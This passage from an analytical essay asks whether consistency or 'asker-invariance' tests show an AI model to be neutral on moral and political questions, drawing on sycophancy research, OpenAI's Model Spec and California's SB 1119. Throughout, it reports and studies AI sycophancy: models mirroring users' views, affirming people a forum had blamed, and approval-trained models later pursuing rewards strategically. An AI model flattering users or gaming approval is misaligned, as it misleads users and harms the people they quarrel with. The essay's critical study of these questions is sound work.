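Responsibility did best, but that is no reason to think it is the right value for settling quarrels. Suppose a woman leaves a family business to become a painter, and her brother resents running it alone. A model that prioritizes responsibility might side with him, while one that prioritizes self-expression might side with her. Both models could give the same verdict whichever sibling told the story, and both would then get a perfect score on that quarrel. Responsibility's 23 percent is also close to the coin-toss rate of 25 percent, so even the best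 result doesn't show that the model applied its value with much skill.

### Does consistency training fix the bias in place?

A developer can also train for invariance directly. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, record the model's answer to a plain question. They then add a cue, such as the user saying they like answer A, and train the model to give its original answer, so nobody has to write an ideal one.

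The researchers tried two versions. One trains the model to respond to the question with the cue in the same words it used for the plain question. The other trains the model's internal activity while reading the question to be similar with and without the cue. On multiple-choice questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer, both versions reduced sycophancy about equally well in models including Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, without making the models less accurate on questions with no cue.

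Write M₀(*q*) for the original model's answer to the plain question. If the training works perfectly, the new model satisfies

M(*q*,*u*) = M₀(*q*) for every asker *u*.

It therefore passes the invariance test while giving everyone whatever bias the plain answer had. In Timoneda's experiment, GPT-5.5's plain answer on abortion averaged 6.79, which is outside the experiment's neutral range. Conservative users were the only group whose average answer was inside that range, and perfect consistency training would give them the plain answer too.

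Irpan and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes the model behaves well on the plain prompt, and that it could otherwise make a model consistently unsafe. When they trained models to resist jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safety rules), they kept only requests that the model had refused in their plain form. That filter works because people can recognise a proper refusal to help build a bomb. A developer could not filter plain answers to disputed moral questions this way without a list of correct answers, which nobody has.

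Irpan and colleagues also mention the risk that the training teaches a model to ignore too much, possibly including relevant facts such as a user's medical training.

Still, consistency training doesn't create the bias in the plain answer, and it may make that bias easier to correct. A developer could first get the model to answer plain questions about abortion in a balanced way, then use the method to extend that balance to users who reveal their politics. If the developer later changed the rules for plain answers, the model could generate new training examples to match. But the developer has to decide what a balanced answer is before the training starts.

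### What could "neutral" mean?

Declining to answer may not make a model neutral. Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* that taking no position tends to help whichever side is already stronger. Refusing can also withhold something people need, such as information about their legal rights. A vaguer reply can favour one side too. If someone asks how much of a budget should go to schools and the model only reports the current share, the user may take that as an endorsement.

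Presenting each side is more informative, but somebody has to decide which sides to include. Fisher and colleagues call this approach "reasonable pluralism", after the philosopher John Rawls, who deliberately left "reasonable" vague. Few people would want a model to give the case for slavery as much space as the case against it, but leaving out a view because it is unreasonable means taking a position on it.

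A model could instead match the middle of public opinion. That requires choosing a public, since the middle view on guns in Brazil may not be the middle view in the United States. A model that does this still takes a position because, as Fisher and colleagues point out, moderate views are political views too. In a society where most people accepted slavery, a model that matched public opinion would have accepted it as well. A yes-or-no question has no middle answer, so matching the public means giving everyone the majority's answer.

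Following the experts works well when there are experts and they agree, which is why Timoneda could set a target for climate change. Economists can estimate how much an inheritance tax would raise, but they can't say, as economists, whether it would be fair. Treating moral philosophers as the experts on that question would be controversial, and they disagree about it anyway. Even where experts agree, their view may be closer to one party's than the other's, so a model that follows them will look partisan to some users.

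Anthropic's stated policy combines two of these ideas. Claude should be factually accurate and try to represent several perspectives where there is no "empirical or moral consensus". This seems a sensible compromise, but what it requires depends on whose consensus counts. For example, biologists agree about evolution, but the public in some countries does not.

A model could follow any of these policies and give every asker the same answer. The invariance test therefore can't help a developer choose between them.

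Fisher and colleagues conclude that full political neutrality is impossible. Besides the objections to silence and to the centre, they argue that the ideal of neutrality itself favours values such as tolerance and civility. They add that neutrality is hard to verify, because nobody can foresee all of an answer's consequences or be sure of the intention behind it. Models also learn from biased text and biased human ratings.

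Some of these arguments don't fully support the conclusion. A football referee can be neutral between the teams without being neutral about the rules. Similarly, a model committed to tolerance can be neutral between two parties that both accept it. Fisher and colleagues allow that some narrower forms of neutrality may be possible for people who accept such values. *Embracing Contradiction (2025)* cites Rawls's view that neutrality of effect is impossible, because institutions such as schools inevitably influence what people come to believe. A model could describe both sides of the abortion debate with equal care and still persuade more people of one side.

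Fisher and colleagues follow the philosopher Joseph Raz in treating neutrality as a matter of degree, and they propose eight ways to approximate it. One of them, "uniform neutrality", is close to asker-invariance. It requires a model to answer consistently whatever information it has about the user, and to treat comparable topics, such as Trump and Obama, similarly. They note that a model can meet this standard and still give biased answers. Another, "reflective neutrality", is mirroring, which they compare to a therapist repeating a patient's thought back without judging it. They warn that this may reinforce the user's biases.

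A model that mirrors its users treats them equally in the sense that it agrees with each of them, which is why mirroring might be called neutral, odd as that may seem. A consistently partisan model also treats users equally, but by giving each of them the same verdict. Neither kind of equal treatment makes the answers true or gives opposing views a fair hearing.

When Fisher and colleagues tested models' behavior, GPT-4o presented several sides in 99.3 percent of its answers to questions asking for a political opinion. GPT-4o also classified the answers, and human checks agreed with its labels about 75 percent of the time. Models can evidently give balanced answers to a single question, though results from llm-bias-bench suggest that much of this balance disappears when users keep pushing.

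### Is invariance at least a necessary condition?

A defender of the test can reply that passing was meant to be a necessary condition for neutrality, not a sufficient one, so the test shouldn't be expected to identify a neutral model.

Given the earlier premises, if a question has one correct answer for all askers, a model that answers everyone correctly must give them all the same answer. This requirement is also demanding. If two askers each put the same ten questions to a model, and each question has two possible answers, only one in 1,024 of the 2²⁰ possible sets of answers gives both askers the same answers throughout.

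But passing the test is no evidence that a model is balanced rather than partisan. Suppose a tester thinks there is a 40 percent chance that a model mirrors its users, and a 20 percent chance each that it is left-partisan, right-partisan or balanced. If every mirroring model would fail the test and every other model would pass, a pass raises the chance that the model is balanced from 20 to 33 percent, and the chance that it is partisan in either direction from 40 to 67 percent. The tester now knows that the model doesn't mirror its users, but should be more worried about partisanship than before.

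The defence is weaker still when people use the test to rank or train models. A model that fails can be more accurate than one that passes, as the earlier bounds on false answers showed. A partisan model may also influence politics in a way that a mirroring model doesn't, because it pushes all its users in the same direction. Fisher and colleagues cite research in which politically biased models influenced people's decisions even when they knew about the bias.

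People don't even agree that neutrality requires invariance, since anyone who accepts reflective neutrality will reject the requirement. That seems a good reason to doubt that mirroring should be called neutrality. But it means that the test's defender has to argue for a particular conception of neutrality and can't rely on the argument about truth.

Testers can avoid most of the confusion by publishing both what a model says and how much its answers change. For GPT-5.5 on abortion, they would report the midpoint of 6.61 and the gap of 3.58. Fisher and colleagues suggest a similar "political nutrition label" that would list a model's leanings on different kinds of issue. People who disagree about where the neutral point is could then use the same label to judge the model for themselves.

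## Is changing the answer a fault if no moral answer is correct?

Emotivists think that moral answers are neither true nor false, so they can't complain that one of a mirroring chatbot's answers must be false, but they may still object to mirroring. Researchers who criticise sycophancy don't always claim to know the right answers. In a preprint about personal advice, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) say that personal and social questions "lack ground truth" and that they aren't trying to define how a model should ideally behave, but they still conclude that developers need to address sycophancy.

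People can object to mirroring, where a model matches its moral answers to the asker's views, without assuming any moral truths. They might say that the model expresses attitudes that clash, says things it doesn't believe, changes its answer just to please the asker, or harms people. But each of these complaints either doesn't apply to some models that fail the asker-invariance test or applies to some that pass it.

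### Attitudes that clash

Suppose a chatbot tells an animal-rights campaigner that eating meat is wrong and tells a meat-eater that it isn't. If the first answer expresses disapproval of eating meat and the second expresses tolerance of it, the chatbot has expressed two attitudes that nobody could coherently hold at once. Quasi-realists can therefore object to the change of answer, and so can contextualists such as Björnsson and Finlay, who explain moral disagreement as a conflict between attitudes.

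Emotivists can object too, but they need to explain why a clash matters, since a football fan who cheers for both teams seems odd rather than blameworthy. They could say that moral talk helps people settle how to live together. If a chatbot tells Ana that she needn't apologise for missing Ben's wedding and tells Ben to insist on an apology, it makes their quarrel harder to settle. Error theorists can agree, because this claim is about the effects of moral talk, not its truth.

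This objection applies even if the chatbot has no feelings. A bank's letter that begins "We regret to inform you" expresses regret even if nobody at the bank feels any.

The invariance test detects clashes between answers to the same question but not between answers to different questions. A model might tell everyone that hurting animals for fun is always wrong and that there is nothing wrong with fishing for sport, while accepting that the hooks hurt the fish. It would pass the test despite expressing attitudes that clash.

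### Saying what one does not believe

In the dictionary sense, a sycophant's praise is insincere. According to Ye and colleagues, early writers on AI safety often kept part of this meaning and described sycophancy as strategic or deceptive.

A moral answer can be insincere even if there are no moral facts. Someone who boos a play they enjoyed misleads the audience about their opinion, although a boo is neither true nor false. Emotivists, who think moral claims express attitudes in a similar way, can therefore object to insincere moral answers, as can realists, quasi-realists and relativists. On simple speaker subjectivism, an insincere moral claim is usually also false, because it misreports the speaker's attitude. Error theorists can't sincerely assert that eating meat is wrong, but they can still object when a speaker misrepresents their own beliefs.

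This complaint supports an argument much like the tester's original one. If a model holds the same view of meat throughout two conversations but gives conflicting answers, at least one answer misrepresents its view. The argument needs no premise about moral truth, but it assumes that the model has a settled view. If a model has no moral views, a verdict it gives to everyone is no more sincere than one it changes for each user.

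A devil's advocate can change sides without deceiving anyone. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public description of how the company's models should behave, gives the example of a user who writes, "Taxes are bad. Change my mind." The model should respond with a case for taxes, and if another user asks for a case against them, it should generally provide that too. A tester who took the two replies as the model's own views would report a failure of invariance, even though the model misled neither user.

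A model can also pass the test by giving every user the same answer from an assigned role. For example, OpenAI lets developers tell a model to answer as someone who opposes affirmative action. If a user then asks, "Do you believe in affirmative action?", the model should say no. OpenAI acknowledges that the user may not know about the instruction, so users could mistake the role for the model's own view.

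### Changing the answer because agreement pleases

OpenAI wrote in 2025 that a model should not change its stance "solely to agree with the user". The word "solely" allows the model to change its answer when the user offers a good argument, so whether the change is a fault depends on the reason for it. Similarly, a film critic who takes money for a favorable review has done something objectionable whether or not there are facts about which films are good.

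This complaint relies on a distinction between considerations that bear on a question and those that don't. Realists can say that a user's pleasure at being agreed with is no evidence about whether eating meat is wrong. Quasi-realists can say that animals' suffering is a reason to disapprove of eating meat and that the user's pleasure isn't. Emotivists can prefer attitudes formed by learning about farms to those formed by seeking approval. Error theorists don't think anything could show that eating meat is wrong, but they can point out that flattery is a poor guide to whether chickens suffer.

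Speaker subjectivists have more difficulty calling a changed answer a fault if they think the question is about the asker's own standards. The asker's opinion is then evidence of the correct answer, so a sycophantic model and an accurate one may both use it. The two would still give different answers when the asker's opinion is wrong by those standards.

A developer could also worry about sycophancy without having any view about moral truth, because researchers have linked it to problems outside ethics. Ye and colleagues describe work that traces sycophancy to training on human approval, which teaches models to give answers that earn good ratings. They also cite evidence that models trained to seek approval in simple conversations can go on to pursue rewards in more strategic ways.

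The invariance test can provide good evidence of this fault. If a persona includes only a political label or a bare opinion, and the model's answer moves toward it, no new argument can explain the change. But suppose a company trains a model on ratings from users who mostly eat meat, and the model learns to tell everyone that eating meat is fine because that answer earns the highest average rating. The model passes the test because it gives the campaigner the same answer as everyone else, even though it learned that answer by pleasing people.

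### Harm to users and other people

Flattery may also do harm, and researchers can try to measure it. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) did a study separate from the ELEPHANT benchmark, *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. They first gave 11 models 2,000 posts from "Am I the Asshole?" whose writers the forum had blamed. On average, the models affirmed what the writer had done in 51 percent of cases. The Decoder reports one example, in which someone had hung their rubbish on a tree in a park that had no bins. The top human reply explained that visitors are supposed to take their rubbish home, but GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable".

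Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four quarrels, adapted from posts whose writers the forum had blamed. They read a reply that either affirmed what they had done or agreed with the forum. In the third, participants discussed a real conflict of their own in an eight-round chat with a model set up to be sycophantic or not.

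Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how much they felt they were in the right and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for example by apologising or changing their behaviour. The table shows how much higher or lower the average ratings were with the sycophantic replies.

| Experiment | Participants | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel, with warm or neutral wording | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
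| Imagined quarrel, with a reply said to come from a person or an AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

In the live chat, sycophancy made people feel about 25 percent more in the right and about 10 percent less willing to repair the relationship. Neither a friendly tone nor the supposed source of the reply made a significant difference to these two ratings. Cheng and colleagues also found an apology or an admission of fault in 75 percent of the messages that participants wrote to the other person after a non-sycophantic reply, compared with 50 percent after a sycophantic one.

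The sycophantic replies mentioned the other person's perspective less often, which may partly explain the effect. But participants rated these replies 9 to 15 percent higher in quality and said they were more likely to come back for similar advice. User ratings therefore seem a poor way to judge whether advice helped.

The experiments don't show how much of the difference comes from flattery. They had no neutral condition, because people often took replies meant to be neutral as approval. Affirmation may have made people more stubborn, or criticism may have made them more conciliatory. Cheng and colleagues also measured what people intended to do, not whether they later reconciled.

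Calling the effect a harm raises a further problem. For the imagined quarrels, the researchers could rely on the forum's verdict that the participant was at fault. Nobody had judged the real conflicts, and some participants may have been right not to apologise. Saying that they were worse off assumes that an apology would have been good.

That assumption needn't be moral. If Ana wants her friend back and a chatbot talks her out of apologising, it has set back her aims. If Ben spends years feeling hurt, he suffers whatever anyone thinks about ethics. Subjectivists, emotivists and error theorists can all recognise these effects. They disagree with realists only about what it means to say that causing them is wrong.

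An invariance test doesn't measure effects on users. A model that told everyone "You never owe your relatives an apology" would pass, and it might damage as many families as a sycophantic model would.

### How developers and legislators describe the fault

OpenAI's 2025 wording combines several of these complaints. It says that the facts in an answer to an "objective" question shouldn't depend on how the user phrases the question, and that the model should explain its assumptions and give thoughtful reasons when answering "subjective" questions. The rule against changing a stance solely to agree appears in the passage on objective questions, so it is unclear whether it covers "Is it wrong to eat meat?" Elsewhere, though, OpenAI treats some moral questions as having plain answers. For example, the model should simply say yes when asked whether tall people should be allowed to play sports.

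OpenAI also gives "I like whichever president you like!" as an example of a bad reply, describing it as neither objective nor helpful. In this reply, the model openly states that it will mirror the user. A test that compared only wording would not catch this, because every user could receive the same sentence.

Users can override the rule against sycophancy with an explicit instruction. That makes sense if the fault is misleading users, because someone who asks for flattery knows what they are getting. It makes less sense if the fault is harming other people, because Ana can agree to hear only praise, but she can't consent for Ben if that harms him.

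In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values, including faithfulness to human intent and support for human agency, as announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that users can still ask for a particular perspective, but that the model should not assume they want one just because it thinks they would like to hear it.

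In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes a passage from the new spec that warns against two opposite mistakes. A model that "optimizes for immediate approval" serves people badly in situations they didn't foresee, while one that privately decides what someone "really" wants substitutes its own judgement for theirs. The model should therefore consider how a user might respond to new information or more time to think, without treating its prediction as the user's decision.

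This is close to the version of speaker subjectivism that appeals to what people would disapprove of under ideal conditions, but with a restriction. Even if a model could predict that the meat-eater would change his mind after a day in a slaughterhouse, it should tell him what happens there and let him reach his own conclusion. OpenAI can defend that policy without saying whether any answer about meat is correct. The company has a similar reason for not letting models use its view of what is good for society to choose which instructions to obey. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says that letting them do so would involve "adjudicating morality at a very broad level".

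Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with the constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026, which emphasises character and virtue. Someone who judges models by their character could criticise flattery as a vice, much as people criticise a friend who agrees with everyone. A single flattering reply would matter mainly as a sign of a general tendency. An invariance test can help find such tendencies, but it can't distinguish a model with firm principles from one that is merely stubborn.

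California's legislators have addressed sycophancy through child safety. Senate Bill 1119 regulates companion chatbots, which the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1119* (2026) describes as tools that simulate human connection. A version of the bill defined sycophancy by its effect on the user's autonomy. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill, known as Adam's Law, on September 10, 2026 (Eichen and Leong, *Adam's Law*, 2026). Operators must now either determine every user's age or give everyone the protections meant for minors. They must also assess risks to children every year and submit to independent audits (GovBuddy, *SB 1119*, 2026).

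Defining sycophancy as impairing the user's autonomy avoids the question of whether the user's opinion is true. It also makes the user's age relevant, because a reply that an adult would easily dismiss may overwhelm a twelve-year-old. A chatbot that answers the child more cautiously would be avoiding sycophancy under this definition, but a tester who ignored age might count the difference against it.

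### Applying the standard to itself

The claim that models should not mirror their users is itself normative, so people who reject moral facts have to explain what they mean by it. Quasi-realists can call it true in their usual thin sense. Emotivists can use it to express disapproval of mirroring and encourage others to disapprove too.

On simple speaker subjectivism, a tester who says that mirroring is wrong means that she disapproves of it. If a product manager likes mirroring and says there is nothing wrong with it, his statement can also be true. Suppose each of them asks a chatbot, "Should models mirror their users?" If the question is about the asker's standards, a chatbot that mirrors them by saying no to her and yes to him has answered both correctly.

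The tester can still oppose what the chatbot did, because she disapproves of it mirroring any user, including the manager. But she can't call the manager mistaken merely because he approves of it. She may have a better argument if they share a deeper aim. For example, if both want users to get an independent second opinion, the manager is mistaken about what his own standards support.

Error theorists think that "Models should not mirror" is false if "should" expresses a moral requirement. But people often use "should" in other ways, as when a chess teacher says that you should move your knight. An error theorist can tell a developer, "If you want users to get a second opinion, you shouldn't build a chatbot that repeats their own." That is a claim about how to achieve an aim, and the developer can check whether it is true.

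Some error theorists deny that there are reasons of any kind, even reasons to do what would achieve our aims. They can still describe the effects of mirroring and tell developers to stop it. OpenAI says most of the *Model Spec* consists of direct instructions to the model. Instructions are neither true nor false, so an error theorist could have written them. Anyone can check whether a model follows them.

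Error theorists believe that no moral answer is correct, so they have to agree with a developer who says there is nothing morally wrong with a chatbot that tells people what they want to hear. But they have to say the same about torture, so their agreement is no special defense of the chatbot.
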